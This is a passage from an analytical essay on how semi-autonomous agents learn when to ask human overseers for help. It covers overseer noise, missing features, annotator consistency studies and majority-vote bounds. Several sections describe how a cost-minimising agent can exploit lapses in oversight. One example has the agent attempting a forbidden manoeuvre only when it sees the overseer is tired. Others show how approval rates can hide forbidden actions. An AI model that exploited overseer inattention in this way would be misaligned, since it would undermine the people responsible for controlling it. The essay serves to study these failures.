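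The improving overseer did about as well as the two better fixed overseers. This fits the paper's argument that early errors stop mattering if the overseer eventually becomes consistent, but the test is an easy one, since an overseer who improves at that rate is perfect by the fifth episode.

Noise could slow learning because the agent needs more answers to estimate a probability near one half than one near zero or one, and because noise can bring the costs of two levels closer together. A stated consistency of 0.8 means p = 0.9, where supervision and human control cost the same in our simplified calculation. At consistencies of 0.9 and 1.0, human control costs less by 0.5 and 1. Basich and colleagues don't say why learning took twice as many signals with the overseer at 0.8, but near-ties may be part of the explanation.

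On one fixed route, with the overseer at 0.9, the agent needed fewer than 40 signals to bring its costs well below those of a car that always drove under supervision. After 100 episodes, it was taking different routes that avoided single-lane roads and areas with many pedestrians and poor visibility, where it would have needed more help.

Level-optimality can't show whether the agent hands over the manoeuvres that it should, because it measures agreement with a competence that already includes the overseer's errors. Suppose a fifth overseer's stated consistency stayed at 0.6, so that p = 0.8. By the calculation above, the agent's competence for a manoeuvre that the rules say to override would be supervised driving. An agent that attempted it every time could score 100 per cent while one in five attempts went ahead. Detecting this would require a count of the manoeuvres that went ahead against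 the rules. Basich and colleagues report level-optimality, costs, routes and numbers of signals, but not that count. Manoeuvres at intersections always succeed in this simulation, so a missed override doesn't show up as a higher cost either.

Their second simulation included the harm. A car had to pass an obstacle by driving into the oncoming lane, and a crash had a very high cost in the agent's own model. The agent reached level-optimality on all reachable states after just over 100 signals. In the May 2020 delivery simulations, the robot needed about 275 signals in one experiment and about 375 in another to learn its competence. These totals can't be used to compare the overseers, because the number of situations the agent has to learn about differs between simulations.

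### Overseers who change

The theorems need an overseer whose feedback distribution stays fixed, and people get tired, busy and replaced. Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein (2023), in *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness*, address this by adding the overseer's condition to the state that the agent observes. The agent then learns a separate feedback distribution for each operator in each condition. The same convergence proofs apply, provided that the agent can always see which condition the operator is in and that every combination keeps occurring. (They describe the original model as assuming a perfectly consistent human, which is more than its convergence proofs require.)

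They compared the extended model with the original in two simulations. In the first, a drone took photographs with help from an operator who might be available, partly available or busy. The extended model reached 100 per cent level-optimality, while the original stopped at 78 per cent. In the second, delivery vehicles relied on a local operator and a remote one, whose consistency in approving actions was 0.8 on a stable connection and 0.7 on an unstable one. When the weather and time of day also varied between episodes, the original model's level-optimality fluctuated and fell as low as 70 per cent.

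These results are consistent with Theorem 2, which concerns an overseer with one fixed distribution. The original model lumps all of an operator's conditions together, so at best it can learn an average over them. Mahmud and colleagues give the example of a robot assisted by either an expert, who can steer it over ice, or an apprentice, who can't. Each is on duty half the time. The original model treats them as one operator who succeeds on ice about half the time, so the robot always avoids the ice and misses the larger reward it could have reached with the expert.

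Knowing the overseer's condition helps the agent reduce its costs, but can also lead to more forbidden manoeuvres. In the earlier example, the overseer should always override the manoeuvre. If they are alert 80 per cent of the time, when they catch every attempt, and tired 20 per cent of the time, when they catch 70 per cent, they catch 94 per cent on average. An agent that knows only this average expects supervision to cost 10.4. Handing over costs 10, so it always hands over and the manoeuvre never goes ahead. An agent that can see when the overseer is tired expects supervision to cost 11 when they are alert and 8 when they are tired, so it hands over to the alert overseer and attempts the manoeuvre in front of the tired one. Its average cost falls from 10 to 9.6 and it is level-optimal in both conditions, but the forbidden manoeuvre now goes ahead on 6 per cent of occasions.

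## Consistent answers that look random to the agent

So far, the door robot's description of a door has included whether it opens by pushing or pulling. In Basich and colleagues' original example, the description omits this, so every closed door looks the same to the robot. An overseer who approves every push door and refuses every pull door then seems to give different answers to the same question. The robot relies on ε-consistency to tell whether the overseer is careless or the robot's own model lacks something.

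### One description for two kinds of door

Let w be the share of push doors among the closed doors the robot meets, and suppose the overseer is right with probability p at both kinds. The robot hears approval at a push door when the overseer is right, and at a pull door when the overseer is wrong. The approval rate it observes is therefore

wp + (1 − w)(1 − p).

When w = 0.5, the approval rate is 0.5 for any p, so a perfect overseer and one who tosses a coin produce the same rate. The table gives the rate for other mixes of doors.

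| Share of push doors (w) | p = 1 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 66% | 62% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 82% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 90% | 80% |

The missing feature also raises the robot's average charge. With the earlier charges, a perfect overseer, and equal numbers of push and pull doors, a robot that could tell the doors apart would ask at push doors, for a charge of 2, and hand over pull doors, for a charge of 10, averaging 6. A robot that can't tell them apart asks at every door and averages 8.5. If only 30 per cent of the doors are push doors, asking at every door would average 11.1, more than the 10 for handing over, so the robot hands over every door, including those it could open.

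A feature can determine the overseer's answers without affecting the task. Basich and colleagues describe a car waiting behind a parked truck, with a person on board who can take over. The car's planning model leaves out vehicles queuing behind it, because they don't change whether overtaking would succeed. But the person may feel pressure from the queue and take over even when waiting is the safe choice. Designers can't include every feature from the start, because ten extra yes-or-no features would multiply the number of states by 1,024.

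### Flagging a state

Basich and colleagues' remedy, which they call iterative state space refinement, starts by looking for the indiscriminate states defined earlier. In symbols, a state s is indiscriminate if, for at least one action a, every signal σ satisfies

λ̂(σ | s, a) ≤ 1 − δ,

where λ̂ is the agent's estimate of the feedback distribution. The threshold, which in the 2022 article must lie between 1/|Σ| and ε, is now 1 − δ, and the designers set it by choosing δ, the *discrimination slack*.

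Suppose the designers assume the overseer is right at least 90 per cent of the time (ε = 0.9) and set the threshold at 0.85. With equal numbers of push and pull doors, neither approval nor disapproval rises much above 0.5, so the robot flags closed doors as indiscriminate.

Inferring a missing feature from an approval rate of 50 per cent depends on ε, which the convergence proofs in the previous section never used. If the overseer might be answering at random, that rate would be no evidence of a missing feature. But the designers assume that every query has a right answer and that the overseer gives it at least 90 per cent of the time, so carelessness can't explain the rate. The robot must be treating different queries as the same one.

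A short record can look erratic by chance, so the agent also needs enough answers. In July 2020, Basich and colleagues simply required at least 30 visits. In the 2021 and 2022 papers, the agent uses the probability check described earlier, and flags the state only if the recorded answers have a probability below a cut-off whichever signal is correct. (The explanations in both papers reverse the comparison, but only the direction in the pseudocode makes sense.)

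For example, an overseer with ε = 0.9 would make two or more mistakes in five answers about 8 per cent of the time, so two refusals in five answers could well be noise. The chance of 15 or more mistakes in 30 answers is about 4 in 100 million.

These figures include all records with at least that many mistakes. If the agent instead uses the probability of the exact record, as it appears to in the pseudocode, the check stops working as the record grows, because any long sequence of answers is improbable. With ε = 0.9, even 44 approvals in a row have a probability below 0.01. A fixed cut-off would then let every frequently visited state through, and only the confidence threshold would filter states.

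### Finding the missing feature

Once the robot has flagged a state, it searches the features that its sensors record but its planning model doesn't use. For doors, these might be size, colour and opening mechanism. In the July 2020 version, the robot scores each feature by how strongly it correlates with the answers in the flagged state. In the later versions, it uses mRMR, a standard method for selecting features that are informative about the answers and don't duplicate each other. The robot can also consider sets of features, since some matter only in combination.

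The robot then splits its log of answers into two parts. It adds the candidate feature to its model of the overseer, retrains the model on the first part, and tests the predictions on the second. In the 2021 and 2022 papers, it scores them with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance. If the improvement is large enough, the robot adds the feature to its planning model and plans again. With equal numbers of push and pull doors and a perfect overseer, adding the opening mechanism raises the coefficient from about 0 to 1.

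All of this uses answers the overseer has already given, so it adds no work for them. The agent also doesn't have to relearn how its actions affect the world, because Basich and colleagues assume its model is accurate wherever the overseer lets it act alone.

The amount of improvement to require is a matter of judgement. In their 2022 experiments, the coefficient had to be positive and rise by at least 0.2. In 2021, Basich and colleagues required a coefficient above 0.5 and a rise of at least 0.05. They warned that stricter requirements could miss features that affect only a few states, or even one.

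The method guarantees that after some point no state is indiscriminate, provided that the overseer is ε-consistent, the robot can record every feature the overseer uses, and every query gets enough answers. But the proof allows the process to stop with some of the overseer's features missing, as long as no state remains flagged as indiscriminate. A robot with no flagged states may therefore still confuse push doors with pull doors.

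### When the noise allowance hides an exception

Suppose nine in ten closed doors are push doors, the overseer is perfect, and the designers assume ε = 0.9. The robot observes approval 90 per cent of the time. Any allowed threshold is below 0.9, so the robot doesn't flag the state. The noise check wouldn't help either, because an overseer who is right 90 per cent of the time would also give about 90 approvals and 10 refusals in every 100 answers. The robot therefore treats every justified refusal at a pull door as the overseer's mistake.

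The earlier table shows why more answers of the same kind can't help. A perfect overseer produces 90 per cent approval when 90 per cent of the doors are push doors, and so does an overseer who is right 90 per cent of the time when all the doors are push doors. If the designers estimated the overseer's reliability from this log, they would get 0.9 and think it confirmed their assumption.

The robot never starts the search, even though searching would have worked. The refusals all occur at pull doors, and the opening mechanism predicts them perfectly.

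With a perfect overseer, the robot misses any exception that makes up less than 1 − ε of the cases, so a lower threshold hides larger exceptions. If the designers assume ε = 0.8 to allow for a distracted overseer, the robot can miss exceptions that make up to a fifth of the cases. A less reliable overseer can make an exception easier to notice. With a threshold of 0.85, the robot would not flag a perfect overseer's 90 per cent approval, but it would flag the 82 per cent approval it sees when p = 0.9.

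While the robot asks before opening each door, the overseer can refuse at the pull doors. The danger comes if the robot gains permission to act without asking. In the 2022 driving simulations, a rule stood in for the overseer's consent by letting the car add the unsupervised level if the likelihood of an override was below 0.15 in the navigation task, or 0.05 in the more dangerous overtaking task. If a door robot applied the 0.15 limit to its estimated refusal rate across all closed doors, a rate of 10 per cent would pass, and the robot would then try to open pull doors with nobody there to stop it.

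Raising the threshold would expose rarer exceptions but also cause false alarms. Say the designers assume ε = 0.98 and set the threshold at 0.97, but the overseer is actually right 95 per cent of the time. The robot would then flag states that aren't missing any features and keep searching for features that don't exist. It seems sensible to accept more false alarms where a wrong approval could do serious harm. Basich and colleagues allow for adjusting the slack through expert knowledge, testing before deployment or tuning during operation, but their definition doesn't tie it to how harmful a mistake would be.

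Adding a feature for another reason can also reveal a hidden exception. Suppose the robot meets 100 closed doors equally often, and all ten pull doors are in an old building with ten push doors. If the robot starts to distinguish buildings because that helps at crosswalks, the approval rate for doors in the old building is 50 per cent, and the robot flags them. The July 2020 version could block this discovery, because it doesn't allow a new feature to turn any acceptable state into an indiscriminate one. In the later papers, Basich and colleagues drop that condition and say such a change can't happen, since the original state no longer exists once the robot has split it. The original state is gone, but one of the new states can still be indiscriminate.

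### The campus robot

The July 2020 paper tests refinement on a simulated campus where a robot delivers packages. At first, the robot's model included only the traffic at crosswalks and whether each door was open or closed. The simulated overseer also considered visibility at crosswalks, the size of doors, and whether they opened by pushing or pulling. Of its answers, 5 per cent were random. To make the search harder, Basich and colleagues included misleading features. In one building, for example, a door's colour always matched its size.

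With random destinations, the refined system came close to 100 per cent level-optimality, while the standard system gained only a few percentage points. When every delivery had the same start and destination, the standard system stayed below 40 per cent on the states it visited. It was more than 40 points behind the refined system despite having received over 100 more feedback signals. These scores must measure the robot against the best level given all the overseer's features. Otherwise, a standard system that has settled would count as level-optimal on its own coarse description.

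In the fixed task, refinement failed at the crosswalk because the route had only one, so visibility there never varied and the robot couldn't learn that it mattered. Even with a sensor for the right feature, a robot may need to experience both conditions to learn that the feature matters.

Basich and colleagues report a slack of δ = 0.95 in this paper, which can't be right because their definition requires δ to be below 0.75 when there are four signals. With a slack of 0.95, the robot would flag a state only if every signal had a probability of 0.05 or less, which is impossible because the four probabilities add up to 1. It would never have flagged anything, yet it did find missing features. They probably meant a confidence threshold of 0.95, which corresponds to a slack of 0.05. With that threshold, the robot would not flag fully described states, because the overseer's usual answer had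 a probability of at least 0.96, including the times a random answer happened to match it. The 2021 paper repeats the figure, so the error was probably a confusion of the slack with the threshold rather than a typo.

The overseer in the 2021 simulation also considered how many pedestrians were around, which the robot couldn't sense. Over 200 episodes, the robot found the other three missing features and added the time of day as a substitute for pedestrian traffic. It reached roughly 100 per cent level-optimality over all states and more than 90 per cent over those it visited. The standard system also scored about 93 per cent over all states, because most states had no obstacle and the robot could already act alone there.

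In the July 2020 paper, Basich and colleagues warn that substituting a correlated feature for the real one can mislead the robot in parts of its environment where the two features aren't correlated. On a campus, this might happen at a crosswalk that is busy at unusual hours.

The method was also tested on a physical robot, a TurtleBot3, in a space with push and pull doors. The robot first took the shortest route and needed a person to open a pull door. After adding the door's type to its model, it avoided that door but still tried another pull door, because it couldn't yet tell whether the overseer objected to all pull doors or just the first one. After another refusal, it took a longer route that used only push doors.

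### Cautious, conscientious and rushed drivers

For the 2022 article, Basich and colleagues simulated people with different habits in their two driving tasks. The cautious driver distrusted the car in bad weather and took over if, for example, it tried to overtake in snow. The conscientious driver worried about holding up traffic and often took over when another vehicle was waiting behind. The rushed driver, used only in the overtaking task, took over if the car waited too long or failed to go when it had priority. The car could record the weather, time of day and nearby vehicles, but its planning model initially used none of them.

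In the navigation task, the refined system reached 100 per cent level-optimality on the states it visited with both the cautious and the conscientious driver, and it needed far fewer signals than the standard system. It added only features that the driver used. In the overtaking task, the refined system reached or came close to 100 per cent with all three drivers in fewer than 50 signals. Without refinement, the car often settled on full human control, which was correct in some conditions, such as snow with the cautious driver, but unnecessary in others.

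Basich and colleagues don't report the noise level or the slack for these drivers, so we can't tell how rare an exception would have to be for the car to miss it. Their results show that refinement can find the features behind a person's answers, but not whether those answers are justified. The weather doesn't affect the simulated car's abilities, so the cautious driver's refusals are unnecessary given how well the car can drive. After refinement, the car learns to predict these refusals accurately and plans around them.

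### Hidden context in preference learning

The same problem arises when a model learns from people's comparisons. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's feedback but isn't an input to the model that learns from it. One example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. As with the pull doors, training counts the answers of students who need the grant, but the model has no input that explains why those answers differ. If the only options are to mention the grant or omit it, the majority's preference wins, however valuable the information is to the minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that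 with more options, standard training ranks each one by the average probability that people prefer it to the others, a voting rule known as the Borda count.

Their method for detecting hidden context resembles the search for indiscriminate states. It estimates a range of scores for each response rather than a single score, then calculates r², the share of the variation in scores that the visible features explain. In one version of the method, r² was 0.89 on data where people judged only helpfulness and 0.77 on data where they judged only harmlessness. When the researchers combined the data without labeling which standard applied, r² fell to 0.53. A low r² suggests that a feature is missing but doesn't identify it.

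Later work treats such disagreement as information about the people giving the feedback. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) suggests, among other approaches, looking for distinct types of user and using causal methods to identify what drives their judgements. It helps to know first how much of the disagreement is noise. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that no number of anonymous two-way choices can show how much is noise, because the same approval rate could come from people who all waver or from people who hold firm but opposite views. Asking the same person twice can distinguish these cases. If answers from different people conflict more often than repeated answers from one person, the difference measures the lasting disagreement between people. Saravanan and colleagues tested this only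 on synthetic data built to match their proofs.

We can apply their result to the robot by replacing different people with different doors. In the case where the robot missed the exception, the overseer was perfect and 10 per cent of the doors were pull doors. Two answers at randomly chosen doors then differ 18 per cent of the time, but two answers at the same door never do. If all the doors were push doors and the overseer were right 90 per cent of the time, two answers would differ 18 per cent of the time in both cases. A robot that can recognise a door it has visited before could detect that it is missing a feature by asking again at that door. This works only if the overseer judges the door afresh each time and, as before, consistent answers can still be wrong.

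## How much people's answers vary in practice

Programmers set how noisy the overseers were in the simulations. To find the repeat-disagreement rate d for a real person, researchers have to ask that person the same question at least twice. Comparing single answers from different people doesn't give direct evidence about epsilon-consistency, because epsilon-consistency is an assumption about one overseer.

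Researchers rarely ask the same person the same question twice. For *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on computational linguistics and found 56 that reported how often annotators, the people who label data, agreed with themselves. In most of the papers that gave enough detail, researchers had repeated the items within a single session, so annotators might have remembered their first answers.

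### The same question, days or weeks later

One of the most detailed records of this variation comes from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), in which people decided which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Participants saw 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs were repeated in every session, with the patients and their details reordered to make them harder to recognise. In the larger of two experiments, each of these six pairs appeared twice per session, and the researchers analysed answers from the 52 people who had answered at least half of the questions.

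They measured how often each person made their own most common choice. On three easy pairs, where over 99 per cent of all answers favoured the same patient, people made their usual choice 99.0 to 99.6 per cent of the time. On three pairs that divided the participants, the figure was 85.8 to 87.9 per cent, and individuals ranged from 50 to 100 per cent. Only five of the 52 participants were fully consistent on all six pairs.

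Few of these changes can have been slips of the finger, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back less than 2 per cent of the time. They don't seem to have been rushing either, since on the hard pairs they took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice (on one pair, an average of 13.7 seconds against 9.1). Their answers were least stable when their other choices implied that they valued the two patients almost equally.

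When an overseer can only answer yes or no, a small change in judgement either goes unrecorded or, on a close call, reverses the answer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar pairs of chatbot responses were on a five-point scale, then rated 24 of the pairs again after a delay. They repeated their exact rating for 16 to 19 of the 24 pairs, depending on the kind of similarity, and never changed a rating by more than one point.

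Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a similar but larger kidney study in *Moral Change or Noise?*, analysing 404 participants who had completed at least three of five sessions, spaced about 45 hours apart on average. Depending on the pair, people departed from their usual choice 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the comparison involved more trade-offs. This measure overstates people's consistency because it counts whichever choice they made more often as the usual one. Someone who decided ten answers by coin toss would still match their "usual" choice about 62 per cent of the time.

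People change their answers more often in labelling tasks. Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 people label 50 items in each of four tasks and repeat the work two weeks later. The tasks included judging whether a message was offensive and whether one sentence followed from another. Overall, people changed 25.8 per cent of their labels. The researchers had chosen items on which earlier annotators disagreed, so this figure applies to hard items rather than typical ones.

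In a separate study of hate speech, *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) had 22 people who spoke German and English label 96 texts twice, two to eight weeks apart. The participants changed 25.5 per cent of their labels. Half of the texts were in the other language the second time, but participants changed their labels for these slightly less often than for the rest.

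The least consistent person in the hate-speech study agreed with their own earlier labels only 20 per cent of the time. Independent errors can't explain this, because with two labels even someone who tosses a coin agrees with themselves about half the time. This person must have judged by a different standard in the second round, perhaps by moving the line between hateful and not hateful. They were paying attention to the texts, because like everyone else in the analysis they correctly labelled all the clear-cut examples that the researchers planted in both rounds.

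There is less evidence on preferences between chatbot responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of responses to questions they had once asked a chatbot, then compared them again three days later with their first choices hidden. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0 per cent of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9 per cent where the first preference had been strong and 58.6 per cent where it had been slight. The other 32 per cent may not all be reversals, because a second answer of "about the same" would also count as a change. With so few people and comparisons, the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance.

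Sometimes a person's answers vary because they have no preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched an existing set of ratings for cases where someone had scored the same chatbot response more than once. One person had scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The researchers selected such cases because the scores differed, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

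At the other extreme, a scholar who labelled the grammar of medieval Latin documents for *Correction as Annotation* (2026) agreed with their own decisions from weeks or months earlier in at least 99.3 per cent of cases. The cases were stock phrases that recur throughout the documents, and the author treats the figure as an upper limit. So d can be below 0.01 or around 0.3, depending on the question.

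### One person twice, or two people once

Several of these studies also allow a comparison between people. The table shows how often two answers to the same item conflict.

| Task | One person asked twice | Two people asked once |
|---|---|---|
| Is the message offensive? | 25.6% | 31.7% |
| Is the message positive, negative or objective? | 30.8% | 36.4% |
| Does one sentence follow from the other? | 27.4% | 41.4% |
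| Does the word refer to something? | 19.5% | 23.8% |
| Is the text hateful? | 25.5% | 35.8% |
| Which patient gets the kidney? (most divisive pair) | about 20% | about 50% |

The first five rows come from the two labelling studies. We calculated the last row from Boerstler and colleagues' averages for a pair that split the answers 53 to 47. The 20 per cent figure allows for some people's answers being more stable than others'. If all 52 people had been equally stable, it would be nearer 24 per cent.

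The gap between the columns measures lasting disagreement between people, by the reasoning of Saravanan and colleagues in the previous section. The gap is about 10 points for hate speech, so annotators' inconsistency with themselves could account for around 70 per cent of their disagreement with each other. It could account for only about 40 per cent for the kidney pair. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes a case study closer to the kidney result, in which disagreement came mainly from annotators' stable personal tendencies.

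A designer who used the second column to estimate d would underestimate how consistent the overseer is. For the kidney pair, the estimate would be 0.5, the same as for coin tosses, but the average participant made their usual choice 86 per cent of the time. Disagreement between people is more useful as a guide to which questions are hard. In the hate-speech study, individuals tended to change their minds on the same texts that people disagreed about, with a correlation of 0.62.

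Overseers can also differ because they attend to different things. In early tests on a prototype self-driving vehicle, Basich and colleagues found that even a model built with expert knowledge may lack features that a person uses when giving feedback. Suppose one safety driver always takes over in the rain and another never does. Each has a d of zero, but if the car pools their answers, its model can't account for the difference unless it includes which driver is on duty.

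### Turning changed answers into errors

The formula from the second section turns d into an error rate when there are two possible answers. For offensive messages, d is 0.256, so

p = (1 + √(1 − 2 × 0.256)) / 2 ≈ 0.849,

and the error rate e is about 15 per cent.

This assumes that every message has a correct label, that the two answers are independent, that annotators are right more often than not, and that they have the same error rate on every message. The last assumption is clearly false, and it makes the result too low. If annotators instead always labelled 48.8 per cent of the messages correctly and tossed a coin for the other 51.2 per cent, they would still change 25.6 per cent of their labels, but would also get 25.6 per cent wrong. These are the two extremes when p is at least one half on every message, so the average error rate lies between 15 and 26 per cent.

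Persistent errors add to that, since they don't make people's answers change. The assumption that every message has a correct label is also doubtful for messages the researchers chose because people disagreed about them.

The kidney studies avoid the first problem because the researchers repeated each pair enough times to see each person's usual choice. On the hard pairs, people departed from that choice 12 to 14 per cent of the time, which is an error rate only if the usual choice is the right one.

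### When the agent's behaviour changes the answer

In these studies, the question stayed the same and nothing was learning from the answers. A person who trains an agent watches it improve, and this affects their feedback. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. The researchers had secretly scripted the dog's behaviour. In the first two rounds, some people saw it walk straight through the green squares, some saw it take a safe but roundabout route, and the rest saw it take the best route. In the third round, every dog took the roundabout route.

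Participants rated each step from −50 (severe punishment) to 50 (generous reward). The first step of the third round was identical for everyone, but participants' ratings of it depended on what the dog had done before.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed the green squares | 9.8 | 24 |
| Took the roundabout route | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Took the best route | −10.8 | −18 |

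The experiment shows that the same step can earn praise or criticism depending on what came before. Each person saw only one version, so it doesn't show anyone praising a step and later criticising it. MacGlashan and colleagues regard varying feedback in this way as good teaching, since a trainer can reward an imperfect step while it is an improvement and punish it once the learner can do better.

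A trainer who did this would be following a clear rule, but an agent that recorded the praise and the criticism as answers to the same query would calculate a high d. The ground-truth feedback function can't represent the rule because its only input from the agent's recent behaviour is the previous level of autonomy.

Questions about permission may be less exposed to this problem, because whether a robot can open a pull door doesn't depend on how well it behaved yesterday. But an overseer's trust in the robot might, and someone who has just watched it scrape a door may refuse to let it open the next one, even if that door is lighter. Basich and colleagues concede that an overseer's answers will probably change as the overseer watches the system perform. They expect the answers to settle eventually if the system's capabilities stay fixed, which isn't the case for a robot whose makers keep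 updating its software.

### Fatigue and familiarity

People also tend to give less feedback as training goes on. MacGlashan and colleagues note that the learner may have improved or the trainer may be tired. A competence-aware system that acts under supervision can't easily distinguish these causes, because it counts silence as a signal. When a tired overseer misses more overrides, the system lowers its estimate of the chance of an override, just as it would if the overseer had come to trust it.

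Fatigue could even make someone *more* consistent. Keswani and colleagues fitted a model to each participant's choices in each session and found that people with stable answers relied more and more on the feature they cared about most. The researchers suggest that the cause could be mental fatigue, since a simple rule takes less effort, or that these people's views were settling with practice, but they couldn't tell which from the choices alone. If the cause was fatigue, d would be lowest when the person was paying least attention to the details of the case.

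Speed isn't a reliable sign of carelessness either. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators went from about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under 9 seconds in a later batch, and they more often gave the same label several times in a row. But they spent about as long on tweets where all three disagreed as on tweets where all three agreed, and the researchers concluded that speed and quality changed independently.

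Some changes in a person's answers over time follow a pattern. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had an expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label what each segment did in the story, then repeat the task months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. The two sequences of labels were nearly the same, but one started a step later than the other. Comparing the labels segment by segment would therefore suggest a high error rate, even though the two readings share most of their structure.

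### What an approval rate reveals

An AI agent that asks its user for permission builds up a log of approvals and refusals. The approval rate is easy to calculate from this log, but it is little help in estimating how often the user errs unless we also know how many requests deserved approval.

Suppose 95 of an agent's 100 requests are acceptable and the user approves 95. The user may have approved exactly the right ones and made no errors. Or they may have approved all five unacceptable requests and refused five acceptable ones, which makes ten errors. In general, if a share w of the requests is acceptable and the user approves a share A, the error rate can be anywhere from

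|A − w| to the smaller of A + w and 2 − A − w.

A user who approves all 100 of these requests without reading them is right about 95 and perfectly self-consistent (d = 0), but has also approved the 5 they should have refused.

A rising approval rate is just as hard to interpret. The agent may be making better requests, the user may have learned what it can do, or the user may have stopped reading. Repeating some requests would measure d, but planting a few that the user clearly ought to refuse would also expose a user who approves everything. Annotation researchers already do something similar. In the hate-speech study, the researchers planted eight texts they had chosen as clear examples of hate speech, and six of the 28 people who finished both rounds mislabelled at least one.

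### One epsilon for every query

A single ε describes these people poorly. In Boerstler and colleagues' larger experiment, participants made their usual choice 93.1 per cent of the time across all the repeated pairs, but the rate was at least 99 per cent for each easy pair and at most 88 per cent for each hard one.

Suppose we count the usual choice as correct and an agent must use one ε for both kinds of question. An ε of 0.85 covers the average person on the hard questions but is too lax for the easy ones, where the agent could dismiss real exceptions as noise. An ε of 0.99 fits the easy questions but would cause false alarms on the hard ones. The lowest figures are the hardest to interpret, because someone who chooses each patient half the time may have no settled view, in which case there is no correctness rate to bound.

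A single measure of inconsistency also doesn't show which way the errors go. Ghafouri and colleagues analysed ratings of how harmful requests to a chatbot were, and found that the less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale than the more consistent half. If low scores lead to permission, the less reliable overseers are also the more permissive ones. The scale may explain part of this gap, since people who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to contradict themselves. The researchers also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so designers can't use these traits to select reliable overseers.

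A model fits the data better when it uses separate error rates for each overseer and each kind of query, and counts wrong approvals separately from wrong refusals. Estimating these rates takes many more answers from overseers than estimating a single ε.

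## How many answers are needed, and which errors repetition leaves

If an overseer's mistakes are independent, an agent can ask the same question several times and take the majority answer. It needs more answers as the error rate e rises toward one half. But repetition can't correct a mistake that the overseer makes every time, and an agent that assumes the mistakes are independent grows more confident in the wrong answer each time it hears it.

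### Taking a majority

Suppose the door robot asks about one door n times, hears "yes" or "no" each time, and follows the more frequent answer. With e = 0.1, the majority of three answers is wrong if at least two answers are wrong, which has probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. With five answers, the probability falls to about 0.009.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives a general formula. The chance that the observed share of wrong answers exceeds e by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). The majority can be wrong only if that share reaches one half, so we set t = ½ − e and get

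P(wrong majority) ≤ exp(−n(1 − 2e)²/2).

Write δ for the highest chance of a wrong majority that we will accept. (In this section, δ no longer means the discrimination slack.) The bound stays at or below δ if

n ≥ 2 ln(1/δ) / (1 − 2e)².

| Error rate (e) | Answers by the formula, δ = 1% | Smallest odd number that works | Answers per query by the formula, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15 | 5 | 36 |
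| 0.2 | 26 | 13 | 64 |
| 0.4 | 231 | about 130 | 576 |

The formula overestimates how many answers are needed, since an exact calculation gives roughly half as many or fewer, but it shows how that number grows with e. Right answers outnumber wrong ones by n(1 − 2e) on average, while the random variation in that lead grows only with the square root of n. At e = 0.4, 25 answers give an average lead of 5 and a typical variation of about 5, so the majority is often wrong. With 100 answers, the average lead is 20 and the variation about 10. Halving 1 − 2e therefore requires four times as many answers. At e = 0.49, the formula gives 23,026.

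The last column of the table covers the case where a robot must settle *all* of 1,000 queries correctly with probability 99 per cent. The chance that at least one majority is wrong is at most the sum of the separate chances (the union bound), so a failure chance of 0.01/1,000 per query is low enough. This multiplies the answers per query by only 2.5, because that number depends on δ only through a logarithm. But the robot still has to ask about every door, so at e = 0.2 it needs 64,000 answers in total.

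The robot can use the formula without knowing e. With two possible answers, d = 2e(1 − e), so (1 − 2e)² = 1 − 2d. The robot can estimate d from its log, and its only assumption about the overseer's accuracy is that they are right more often than not. For example, the annotators who judged offensive messages changed 25.6 per cent of their labels. If their errors were independent and equally likely on every message, a majority vote over 19 answers would be enough for δ = 1 per cent.

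### Learning a rule from single answers

Few overseers will answer the same question 19 times. In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) studied a learner that gets one answer about each of many cases and looks for the rule behind them. Their example is a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from the results of thorough searches. A search sometimes misses something, or finds goods that someone else hid in an innocent traveller's bag. Each result is independently wrong with the same probability e, which is below one half. The official has a finite list of candidate rules, one of which is correct, and chooses the rule that conflicts with the fewest results.

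To see why this works, take a candidate that is wrong about a share x of travellers. It conflicts with a search result when the candidate is wrong and the result is right, or the other way round, which happens at a rate of

x(1 − e) + (1 − x)e = e + x(1 − 2e).

The correct rule conflicts with the results at rate e, and a rule that is wrong about a fraction x of travellers conflicts with them at rate e + x(1 − 2e). With e = 0.2, a rule that is wrong about 10 per cent of travellers conflicts with 26 per cent of the results, compared with 20 per cent for the correct rule. With e = 0.4, the figures are 42 and 40 per cent, so the official needs many more searches to tell the rules apart.

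In Angluin and Laird's proof, the sample has to be large enough that no bad rule is likely to beat the correct one by luck. For N candidate rules, this comes to

2 ln(2N/δ) / (x²(1 − 2e)²)

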